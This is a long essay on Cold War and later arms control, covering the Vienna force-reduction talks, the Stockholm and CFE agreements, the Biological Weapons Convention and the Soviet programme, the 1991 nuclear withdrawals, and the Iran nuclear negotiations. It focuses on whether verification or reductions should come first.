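Jonathan Dean, a former head of the American delegation, suggested another possibility in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna*. Soviet divisions in East Germany might have had fewer men than Western intelligence assumed. Western analysts estimated manpower from the number and type of units, so half-filled divisions would have made their totals too high. In that case, the Soviet Union would have been hiding a weakness. Müller and Albert (2020), in *Whose balance?*, think instead that Soviet officials fudged their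 numbers to make the two sides look equal. Both explanations may be partly right.

The two sides also disagreed about troop ceilings. The East wanted one for each country, mainly to stop the West German army from growing while others shrank. That army made up nearly half of NATO's force in the area. NATO wanted a single ceiling for each alliance so that its members could make up for one another's cuts. The East also wanted to withdraw weapons along with troops. By late 1980 it had mostly given way on these points, at least in principle. It had also resisted inspections, arguing that satellites were enough and that inspectors would be spies.

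### Dropping the demand for data

In August 1983, Hill sent the White House *MBFR Options* (Hill, 1983), a secret paper on whether to keep insisting on agreed troop figures. The Soviet side had recently accepted some on-site inspection in principle, though almost all of it would start only after the cuts were complete. According to the paper, American intelligence could reliably detect large Soviet units leaving, especially with observers at crossing points. But it might miss tens of thousands of extra soldiers spread among the units that stayed, and even regular inspections would not produce a full count. A permanent ceiling therefore needed agreed figures, but a first withdrawal didn't, because observers could watch the units leave.

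The paper considered three policies. The West could keep its demand. It could sign a treaty first and settle the numbers through inspections before anyone withdrew. Or the United States could withdraw 13,000 troops and the Soviet Union 30,000, and they could settle the numbers afterwards. Keeping the demand would probably prolong the stalemate, but officials saw advantages in it. Even a partial agreement would increase the pressure to cut Western defence budgets, and if the next stage failed, it might be politically impossible to send the 13,000 American troops back to Europe. Officials expected Moscow to dismiss a treaty with inspections before withdrawals as a Western effort to prove its own data.

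In December 1985 the West dropped its demand for troop data, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1985). It proposed that the United States withdraw 5,000 troops and the Soviet Union 11,500, and that both alliances then promise not to increase their forces for three years while inspectors checked. Eastern negotiators had often said they would move quickly once the West stopped insisting on data, but in February 1986 they responded with a draft treaty whose inspection measures the White House called "utterly inadequate" (Reagan Library, 1986). Two years later the Federation of American Scientists noted that the talks were still deadlocked over troop data and verification. They closed in February 1989 without a treaty.

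The demand for data was therefore not the only obstacle. But the West had not entirely dropped it either. Instead of asking the East how many soldiers it had, the West was now asking to send inspectors to find out. For Soviet officials who wanted to keep the strength of their divisions secret, the two demands were much the same. Dean supported the offer but thought it included more inspections, and longer ones, than the West needed.

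Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, attributes the failure to senior leaders' lack of interest and to proposals that would not have meaningfully reduced the threat. The 1985 offer was such a proposal, because 11,500 troops were little more than 1 percent of the Warsaw Pact's ground forces in the area. The argument over data lasted nine years partly because neither side badly needed to settle it.

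### Notices and observers first

The conference that the Soviet Union had wanted ended in Helsinki in 1975. Thirty-five states accepted Europe's existing borders and agreed to give each other three weeks' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting foreign observers was optional. Like the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026, these measures did not limit anyone's forces. A government planning an attack could ignore them, but other states could now treat a large unannounced exercise as a warning.

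France then proposed a further conference in two stages, with stronger confidence-building measures first and disarmament afterwards. The measures would apply from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, so they would cover a large part of the Soviet Union. The 35 states adopted a mandate along these lines in Madrid in September 1983. Relations were very bad at the time. Soviet aircraft had just shot down a Korean airliner, and two months later the Soviet Union walked out of talks on medium-range missiles. An agreement was still possible because both sides had accepted the order of the stages and could benefit from the first even if the second never happened.

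The first stage produced the Stockholm agreement of September 1986. Governments had to give notice of exercises involving more than 13,000 troops and open exercises with at least 17,000 ground troops or 5,000 airborne troops to foreign officers. They could not refuse an inspection, but no state had to accept more than three a year, about as many as Khrushchev had offered for nuclear tests. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as the first multinational agreement in which the Soviet Union allowed on-site inspections of its territory to verify arms control.

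If a satellite photographed an unannounced column of tanks near the border between the two Germanys, NATO governments could only ask what it was doing under the Helsinki rules. The Stockholm rules would let them have inspectors there within a day or two, and refusing them would itself suggest that something was wrong.

This kind of inspection was also easier for the Soviet Union to accept than the kind the West wanted in Vienna. Inspectors at an exercise have to judge whether an army is preparing to attack, and miscounting by a few thousand soldiers makes little difference. They do not need to know how many men normally live in each barracks, the information the Soviet Union most wanted to protect.

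### The 1990 treaty

In December 1986, NATO proposed that all 35 states work on further confidence-building measures while the members of the two alliances separately negotiated cuts. The alliance members did not agree on a mandate for the cuts until January 1989. It called for unequal reductions to equal levels and for intrusive verification. Negotiations began that March, and 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 19 November 1990.

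The negotiators started without agreed figures. In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published detailed data on its forces for the first time and claimed "rough parity" with NATO, according to Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. The American government and NATO officials replied that the figures were a statistical trick to hide an overwhelming advantage in tanks and artillery (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*). This was much the same disagreement as in 1976, but nobody delayed the talks over it. It also mattered less because the new talks were about weapons such as tanks, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can count.

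The table compares the treaty's limits, which applied from the Atlantic to the Urals, with what each alliance declared when it signed.

| Weapon | Limit for each alliance | Warsaw Pact declared | Warsaw Pact excess | NATO declared | NATO excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 13,191 | 25,091 | 5,091 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 6,953 | 20,620 | 620 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 12,949 | 34,453 | 4,453 |
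| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 1,572 | 5,939 | None |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | None | 1,736 | None |

Within 40 months, the Warsaw Pact countries had to give up almost 34,700 weapons and NATO about 10,200. Most of NATO's share was East German weapons that Germany had inherited on unification. Without them, NATO's cut was only about 3,700, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) lists the verification measures, including short-notice inspections, monitors who watched the destruction of weapons, and a joint group to settle disputes.

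### The missing weapons

The day before the signing, officials exchanged books of data in Vienna. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks, half as many as it had in 1988. It also listed fewer than 1,000 sites for inspection, although its negotiator had spoken of 1,600 a month earlier. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials soon told President Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. That gap was between 28 and 56 percent of all the weapons the Soviet Union had declared. In 1976, the gap in troop numbers had been about 19 percent of the Eastern figure.

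Soviet diplomats explained that the army had moved or disposed of the weapons before the treaty was signed. It had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. The evidence mostly supported this account. The Soviet foreign minister had sent Washington the same figures in October, and in January 1991 American intelligence reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. Moving the weapons avoided the treaty's limits, but a British minister told Parliament that it was "not illegal" (Hansard, 1991).

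A smaller dispute, over naval forces, was harder to settle. The Soviet high command had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and set up new coastal defence units, then claimed that the treaty did not cover naval forces. These units had 3,738 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces. The 21 other signatories rejected the claim because any government could have escaped the limits by giving its tanks to its navy. The American negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept the claim "over my dead body". In February 1991 the secretary of state, James Baker, announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

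The two sides settled the dispute in June without changing their interpretations of the treaty. In a separate, legally binding statement, the Soviet Union agreed to compensate for the weapons in its naval units by removing the same number elsewhere. It would destroy most of these or convert them to civilian use, and could do about half of this work beyond the Urals. Other countries could demand inspections of the naval units. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* notes that after American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 tanks was 466.5, the Soviet negotiators agreed to destroy or convert 467 inside the treaty area.

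The Soviet Union also promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals (Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991)). It would leave enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm that it had done so. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in July. A dissenting view there, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, was that the Soviet Union had declared false data and should not benefit by having fewer weapons to destroy.

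The West had still insisted on settling the data before any cuts under the treaty began, but only after signing, when every government had an agreement to lose. The treaty allowed 90 days for corrections, and the joint group met almost continuously. This sequence was close to the 1983 idea of signing first and settling the numbers before anyone withdrew, which American officials had expected Moscow to dismiss. By the end, negotiators were also arguing about particular units with known equipment, so they could trade one tank for another, whereas in Vienna they had argued over a total that neither side could prove.

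### Gorbachev or the order of steps

All this may have had more to do with Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, than with the order of the steps. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military and, unlike earlier leaders, accepted that the side with more weapons should make larger cuts. In December 1988 he promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return, much as he and Bush would do with short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. An American intelligence assessment published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media found that about half the promised units and equipment had left Eastern Europe roughly halfway through the withdrawal period. Since Gorbachev was willing to cut forces without a treaty, he hardly needed confidence-building measures to persuade him.

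Gorbachev also overruled his generals when they resisted the CFE limits. In May 1991 he sent the chief of the general staff to Washington with orders "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. The dates support this explanation too. Gorbachev proposed cuts from the Atlantic to the Urals in April 1986, five months before the Stockholm agreement, so he cannot have relied on experience with its inspections. By then the Helsinki measures had been in place for over ten years without leading to any cuts.

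But Gorbachev cannot be the whole explanation, because Leonid Brezhnev accepted the Helsinki measures and the Madrid mandate dates from Yuri Andropov's time in office. Starting with small steps could therefore produce modest agreements without a reforming leader. Under Gorbachev, Soviet negotiators accepted inspections in Stockholm in the same year that they resisted them in Vienna. The leader and the armies were the same, so the difference probably came from what the inspectors would see. The comparison is weaker after the spring of 1986, when both alliances were preparing for new talks and had less reason to rescue the Vienna talks. However, the East had already put forward its inadequate draft in February.

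Other pressures may also have mattered. Bluth, using newly available archives, finds that Soviet military leaders thought in the 1980s that the balance of conventional forces was shifting towards the West. That would have given any Soviet leader a reason to accept limits. A paper for the Carnegie Council argues that progress on conventional forces has generally depended on nuclear relations between Washington and Moscow. The CFE talks followed the INF Treaty of 1987, but good relations could have produced both.

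Soviet records from 1986 to 1988 would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. If confidence-building made the cuts possible, the records should show that officers who had opposed inspections became less worried after NATO inspectors visited, or that Gorbachev cited the visits to win them over. If Gorbachev's change of policy was decisive, they should show that he chose the cuts first and accepted inspections to get them. Bluth's work on the earlier talks suggests that the East wanted to keep its military advantages while limiting West Germany's forces, so deep cuts were unlikely in the 1970s whatever order the negotiators followed.

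On present evidence, Gorbachev's policy seems to have made large cuts possible, and the earlier agreements helped negotiators finish the treaty quickly, in 20 months. The negotiators already had an agreed definition of Europe and a precedent for inspections that no country could refuse.

The CFE treaty survived the end of both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union, and Nelson credits its intrusive confidence-building measures for its durability. But under later leaders, inspections did not resolve the disputes between Russia and NATO. NATO members refused to ratify an updated version of the treaty, signed in 1999, until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia objected to this condition and to NATO's expansion. After fifteen years of inspections, neither side had given way, and Russia suspended its participation in 2007. It left the treaty in 2023.

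## Reductions first: biological weapons and the 1991 nuclear withdrawals

The negotiators in Vienna argued about troop numbers for over fifteen years and never agreed on a treaty that removed any soldiers. In two other cases, governments promised to give up weapons before working out how to count them. In 1972 they banned biological weapons without providing for inspections, and in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced the withdrawal of thousands of nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban on an enormous scale, but it and later Russia seem to have carried out most of the promised nuclear withdrawals.

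### Osgood's unilateral steps

The best-known argument for this order comes from the American psychologist Charles Osgood. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he argued that each superpower saw the other's offers as tricks, so one of them would have to act before they could negotiate usefully. He proposed that this side announce a small concession, invite the other to match it, carry it out on schedule even if the other had promised nothing, and then announce another.

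Osgood set limits on these steps. The rival had to be able to see each one for itself, and none could weaken the state's ability to retaliate against an attack. If the rival responded in kind, the steps could become larger. If it took advantage, the state should resist firmly and then go back to making offers. Osgood called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Unlike a step-for-step exchange, it requires one side to make the first few moves without getting anything in return. Lifland's proposal for an American AI pause relies on a similar hope that the other side will reciprocate.

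The main objection is that the rival may accept the concessions and give nothing back. A small step is safe, but a suspicious rival can dismiss it as propaganda, and a step large enough to convince the rival may be dangerous. How serious this is depends on how much a government values what it gives up. Suppose a matching cut by the rival is worth 10 to a government. If the government values its own weapons at 2, the step is worth taking when the chance of a match is above 20 percent. If it values them at 8, the chance has to be above 80 percent. Governments therefore find it easiest to give up weapons they no longer want, but a rival may not see much goodwill in that.

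### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons whatever other countries did. American officials thought these weapons had little military value because they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Officials worried that poorer countries might acquire such cheap weapons, and they wanted other countries to give them up too.

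Britain had suggested in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies still wanted and which would need stricter verification. The Soviet Union refused to separate the two until March 1971. Britain's draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate reports that a country had used biological weapons, but the final text left this out. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

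The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows work with dangerous germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. A factory can use the same fermentation tanks to make a vaccine or grow anthrax, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. A small facility can also produce a dangerous amount. The Soviet Union would not have accepted intrusive inspections, and Western governments, which doubted that even those would catch a careful cheat, decided that an unverified ban was better than none.

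For chemical weapons, negotiators kept insisting on verification. They eventually got a treaty with strong inspections, but governments did not sign it until 1993.

### The Soviet programme

Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines but actually used modern genetics to develop biological weapons, alongside the army's laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told the US Congress in 1998 that the whole programme had employed over 60,000 people. Its stocks included hundreds of tonnes of anthrax and dozens of tonnes of plague and smallpox. By Alibek's account, one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war came. Other experts have questioned some of his details, but the programme was almost certainly the largest biological weapons programme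 in history.

The first strong sign of the Soviet biological weapons program came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city in 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

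The US government began issuing formal assessments of Soviet compliance with arms control agreements in 1984, and New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020) reviews them from that year onwards. The government accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention but did not know how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. It learned this mostly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention came into force.

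American and British officials visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. In December a Soviet delegation that included Alibek visited former weapons sites in the United States. Alibek had believed the Americans were cheating too and was surprised to find no programme. Nixon's renunciation had been genuine, but more than twenty years later it still had not convinced a senior Soviet official. Osgood's method depends on steps the rival can see, and the Soviet Union could not easily see that American laboratories had stopped making weapons.

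In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he ordered an end to the programme. Russia also agreed to more visits, but these stopped within a few years, and it never opened its main military laboratories. So nobody outside Russia can be sure that the whole programme ended. Similarly, the Washington Times (2025) reports that, according to the State Department, nobody has verified that China dismantled an offensive programme that ran until at least the late 1980s.

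### The attempt to add inspections

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add verification to the convention. Under the 2001 draft, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories, inspectors would visit some of these at random, and governments could request an investigation of a suspicious site. The Bush administration rejected the draft that July. It argued that inspectors would miss a determined cheat but might expose drug companies' secrets and American research on defences against germ weapons.

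Both points had some merit. Random visits to declared laboratories would not find an undeclared one, and the Soviet hosts in 1991 had offered innocent explanations for suspicious equipment. Supporters of the protocol replied that it would make cheating harder and give governments a right to ask questions, which they had lacked after Sverdlovsk. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American officials had secretly built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment, to see whether a terrorist or hostile state could do it unnoticed. The project supported the American claim that inspectors could miss a weapons plant, but it was the sort of research the United States would have had to explain to inspectors.

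The talks might have failed even without the American objection. China, Iran and other countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment, and Western governments refused. But the United States offered no alternative inspections, and in December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. It therefore objected to legally binding inspections in general as well as to this draft.

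Governments took up the subject again in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had agreed on about 93.5 percent of its draft report, including passages they had accepted only informally. This doesn't mean inspections are close, because the passages on verification mostly cover what a further working group should discuss, and delegates still disagree over whether any arrangements could be legally binding.

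The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has questioned the wording on legally binding measures, while India wants any verification to apply equally to every country. The old dispute over export controls continues. The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

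CBW Events also points out that biological weapons have not become widespread in the past half-century, though many people feared they would, and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention's effect is hard to prove, since most armies had military reasons to avoid these weapons. But a ban can discourage countries with little interest in cheating even when it fails to stop one that strongly wants to cheat.

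### The promises of 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells, mines and torpedoes. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in the American stockpile, and Gorbachev replied eight days later. The table compares their main promises.

| Tactical weapons | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
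| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all of them | Destroy all of them, and nuclear mines |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft based on land | Withdraw all, destroy many and store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some and store the rest; destroy the rest too if the United States did the same |
| Weapons for other tactical aircraft | Cut the stock of bombs by about two-thirds | Put them in central storage if the United States did the same |

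Yeltsin repeated the Soviet promises for Russia in January 1992 and offered a somewhat larger cut in aircraft weapons.

The United States avoided a treaty mainly because it wanted Soviet nuclear weapons under secure control quickly, and a treaty could have taken years. In August, hardliners in Moscow had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with nuclear weapons spread across its republics. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that an opposition movement in Azerbaijan had tried to seize some of them.

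Acting separately also let both sides avoid an old bargaining problem. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), a secret American assessment from that November, explains that Moscow had kept its nuclear artillery and missiles in the hope of trading them for cuts in Western aircraft. By October, Moscow was more worried about losing control of the weapons, so it gave them up without the trade.

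Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding treaty with verification. The United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

### What nobody could confirm

Sokov and Potter estimate that the two countries withdrew at least 25,000 tactical weapons and dismantled most of them, a deeper cut than any treaty had achieved. The United States finished in 2003, five years later than planned. Russia probably finished in about 2007.

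The estimate of 25,000 depends on how many weapons the Soviet Union originally had, which nobody outside the country knew. The American assessment was between 7,500 and 15,000, and a later unofficial estimate was almost 22,000. Russia said in 2004 that it had cut the Soviet stock by 75 percent but did not give its original size.

| Soviet tactical warheads in 1991 | Removed by a 75 percent cut | Remaining |
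|---|---|---|
| 7,500 (low American estimate) | 5,625 | 1,875 |
| 15,000 (high American estimate) | 11,250 | 3,750 |
| 22,000 (later unofficial estimate) | 16,500 | 5,500 |

Suppose inspectors had later counted 3,750 warheads in Russia. If the Soviet Union had started with 15,000, Russia's claim would be true. If it had started with 7,500, Russia would have removed only half, less than the 64 percent that a Russian general later said the promises required. To check a percentage, the two sides needed an agreed starting figure, which NATO had asked for in Vienna.

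The two governments also disagreed about what "central storage" meant. American officials thought it meant depots far from the ships and aircraft that could use the weapons. Russian officials thought it meant any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases. American analysts had noted in their assessment, within weeks of Gorbachev's speech, that the term was unclear. A treaty would probably have defined it, but the presidents never did. In 2007 the head of the nuclear department said that Russia could put the weapons back on its ships if necessary.

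Because the promises were only political, the United States had few formal remedies. The U.S. State Department's *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020) describes a country that breaks such a promise as "not adhering" to it and reserves the word "violation" for breaches of legal obligations. In 2004 Russia called its promises a goodwill gesture that did not bind it, but in 2018 it described them as still fully relevant.

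An article for the Acronym Institute argues that unilateral cuts are unstable and can only be a first step, which a formal treaty must replace. Sokov and Potter would also have preferred a treaty but judge the cuts a success because they continued through the 1999 quarrel over Kosovo and Russia's 2004 statement. The cuts lasted, but the promises did not settle later worries about new Russian missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and the two sides had no agreed way to inspect them.

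### Why one promise held better

By 1991 neither military had much use for the weapons it was giving up. Soviet plans for tactical nuclear weapons assumed an offensive deep into Western Europe, which was no longer possible once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and conventional weapons could fill more of their role. The American military chiefs wanted to go further than Bush and eliminate all tactical nuclear weapons at sea. In 1972, by contrast, only the United States saw little use for its biological weapons, while the Soviet Union was about to expand its programme.

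The Soviet Union would also have gained less by cheating on the 1991 nuclear withdrawals than it did by cheating on the biological weapons ban. A thousand hidden artillery shells would have added little to an arsenal that still included thousands of long-range warheads, and the Soviet army would have had to guard them in a collapsing country. A biological arsenal gave the Soviet Union a weapon that its rival no longer had. That arsenal may not have been very useful against a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it was easy to hide, and the Soviet veto in the UN Security Council protected the country from formal punishment.

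Each side could see at least part of what the other was doing in 1991. The other former Soviet republics knew whether the warheads had left their territory, and by May 1992 Russia had collected the tactical warheads from every republic. Foreigners could not watch Russia dismantle the warheads, but collecting them was enough to reduce the danger of theft, the most urgent problem. Governments had no comparable way to see whether a laboratory had stopped making anthrax. A state can also promise to stop an activity while secretly preparing to resume it, as the Soviet Union did during the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–61.

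The 1991 nuclear withdrawals were safer to make because they were easier to reverse. If Gorbachev had broken his promise, the United States could have put its stored weapons back on its ships. Biological weapons are in one way even easier to bring back, because a laboratory can grow a new stock from a few frozen samples. But this helps a government that cheats more than an honest one, because a state that destroys its stock but keeps its factories and scientists gives up little, while one that closes its whole programme may need years to rebuild it.

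The Soviet programme doesn't show that governments should have waited for inspections before banning biological weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union would probably have refused inspections and developed the weapons anyway, and other countries would have had no ban to join. Leaving out verification probably did not cause the Soviet programme, but it made the programme easier to hide and left other governments with no right to investigate after Sverdlovsk.

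Two later attempts to copy the 1991 method suggest that its success depended most on how much the countries valued the weapons. In 2001 President George W. Bush offered to cut the American nuclear arsenal by two-thirds without a formal agreement. President Vladimir Putin was willing to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and they signed a very short one in 2002. In 2013 President Obama proposed that both countries reduce their long-range warheads by about another third through a joint declaration. Russia still wanted those warheads and refused to go lower unless the United States also discussed missile defences and long-range conventional weapons.

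## Preconditions or step by step: Iran and North Korea

Russia never dropped its 2013 conditions for deeper nuclear cuts, so nobody can tell whether those conditions prevented a deal. In two other nuclear disputes, governments dropped a condition after insisting on it for years. The United States and its partners stopped asking Iran to halt uranium enrichment before full negotiations, and Washington stopped asking North Korea to dismantle its whole nuclear programme before receiving anything in return. Agreements followed in both cases, but none of them lasted.

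### Suspension first

About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by removing the other atoms. They have to remove about 800 of the other 993 to make ordinary reactor fuel, which is about 3.5 percent uranium-235. They have to remove 965 to reach 20 percent, and 992 to reach the level for a bomb, about 90 percent. So a country with a stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

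The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Milestones* dates Iran's centrifuge programme to 1985. The outside world learned of the plant at Natanz only in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed it. After so much secrecy, Western governments had good reason to want enrichment stopped before they negotiated, since Iran could otherwise keep adding centrifuges during talks.

At first Iran complied. It agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment in October 2003, went back on the agreement in 2004 and suspended enrichment again that November. But the Europeans wanted the suspension to become permanent, and Iran did not. In March 2005 Iran proposed running up to 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, which the Europeans refused. In August Iran resumed making the gas that centrifuges enrich, and the Europeans broke off the talks.

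In June 2006 the United States, Russia and China joined the Europeans in offering Iran incentives to halt enrichment. The UN Security Council made the halt a legal obligation in July and imposed sanctions in December. Iran refused to suspend enrichment, though it found "elements which may be useful" in the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023*. In 2008 the six powers suggested a smaller first step, in which Iran would stop expanding enrichment and they would seek no new sanctions. Full negotiations still required a suspension.

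The table gives the approximate number of centrifuges enriching uranium each autumn, based on reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

| Year | Centrifuges enriching | American position |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 330 | Suspend before full talks |
| 2007 | 3,000 | Suspend before full talks |
| 2008 | 3,800 | Suspend before full talks |
| 2009 | 3,900 | Talks without suspension |
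| 2010 | 4,800 | Talks without suspension |
| 2011 | 6,200 | Talks without suspension |
| 2012 | 9,900 | Talks without suspension |
| 2013 | Nearly 10,000, with about 9,000 more installed | Talks without suspension |

The number grew more than tenfold while the United States insisted on suspension. It then more than doubled after President Obama dropped the demand in April 2009, so simply agreeing to talk didn't slow the programme either.

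### Why dropping the demand took four years to work

In October 2009 Iran agreed in principle to send most of its low-enriched uranium abroad in return for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Iranian politicians attacked the deal, and the government tried to change its terms. In May 2010 Iran accepted a version negotiated by Brazil and Turkey, under which it would send out 1,200 kilograms. That amount was about three-quarters of its stock the previous autumn, but only about half by May. Iran had also begun enriching to 20 percent, and the United States, France and Russia rejected the offer.

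Iran then set preconditions of its own. In January 2011 it would not discuss the fuel deal or greater openness until the six powers recognised its right to enrich and lifted sanctions. The six powers refused, and the two sides did not agree to negotiate step by step until April 2012.

Over the next eighteen months, Iran's oil exports fell by more than half because the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and American sanctions deterred other customers. In March 2013, American officials told Iranian officials at a secret meeting in Oman that a final deal might allow some enrichment. In June, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator who wanted an agreement.

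The Oman message was a bigger concession than the one in 2009 because it addressed whether Iran could ever enrich, not just whether it had to suspend enrichment first. As long as Iran expected a suspension to become permanent, it had little reason to begin one. It is hard to say how much the message mattered compared with the sanctions and the election, because all three came close together.

### The 2013 freeze

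On 24 November 2013 Iran and the six powers signed an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, which took effect in January.

| When | Iran | The six powers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2014 | Stops enriching above 5 percent, adds no centrifuges, lets inspectors into its enrichment plants daily | Suspend sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and cars |
| By 1 March | Completes half of the agreed dilution of 20 percent uranium | Release $450 million of Iran's frozen oil money |
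| By 15 April | Completes the dilution | Release another $450 million |
| By 20 July | Converts the remaining 20 percent uranium to oxide for reactor fuel | Release the last of eight instalments, for a total of $4.2 billion |

The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the deal a historic mistake because Iran kept all its centrifuges. A year earlier he had drawn a red line at about 250 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran had about 200 kilograms when the deal began, and six months later it had diluted or converted all of it.

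The freeze did much of what the old demand for suspension was meant to do, since it kept Iran from expanding its programme during the talks. Unlike the old demand, it gave Iran something in return. The interim deal held for the further 20 months that negotiators needed to finish the main agreement.

### The 2015 agreement

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, signed on 14 July 2015, ran to more than 150 pages with its annexes. It specified what each side had to do and when, whereas the Baruch Plan had left the later stages vague.

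| Date | Iran | The other parties |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2015 | Starts dismantling equipment | Prepare the legal orders to lift sanctions, with no effect yet |
| 16 January 2016 | IAEA confirms that Iran has cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, cut its uranium stock from over 10 tonnes to 300 kilograms and filled a reactor core with concrete | Lift most nuclear sanctions the same day |
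| October 2023 | Seeks to ratify stronger inspection rules permanently | Seek to end further sanctions permanently |
| October 2025 | Keeps its limits on enrichment level and stockpile until 2031 | End the Security Council's special measures |

Iran did most of the required nuclear work before it got the main sanctions relief. It could risk going first because the agreement specified the relief and left the IAEA, rather than Washington, to confirm that Iran had finished. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. If Iran cheated, any of the other parties could bring back UN sanctions within about a month, and no country could veto this.

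Negotiators also avoided making a full account of Iran's past nuclear work a precondition. The IAEA had long wanted Iran to explain work that looked like weapons research. The deal required Iran to answer the agency's questions by October 2015, but sanctions relief did not depend on complete answers. Critics thought this let Iran get away with lying. Supporters thought that Iran's leaders could not have confessed and that inspecting present activity mattered more.

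### What happened after 2018

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and brought back American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups abroad. Sanctions relief had lasted 28 months, which is why Alexander cites the deal as a warning that Plan A might not last.

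Iran's concessions were harder to reverse than those of the United States. Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of uranium to Russia and could not get it back, whereas Trump could restore sanctions with a signature. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. According to USIP's *Timeline*, neither Trump's economic pressure nor President Biden's return to diplomacy contained the programme.

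Biden's negotiators faced a new dispute over the order of steps. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, wanted the United States to lift all its sanctions, and Iran to verify this, before Iran returned to the limits. The United States wanted both sides to act at the same time. Iran also asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave the deal again, which Biden had no power to give.

Talks resumed under Trump in April 2025. Iran reportedly offered to start by cutting enrichment to 3.67 percent in return for frozen funds and permission to sell oil, but American negotiators later insisted on no enrichment. In June, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions in September. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a longer war in which they killed Khamenei.

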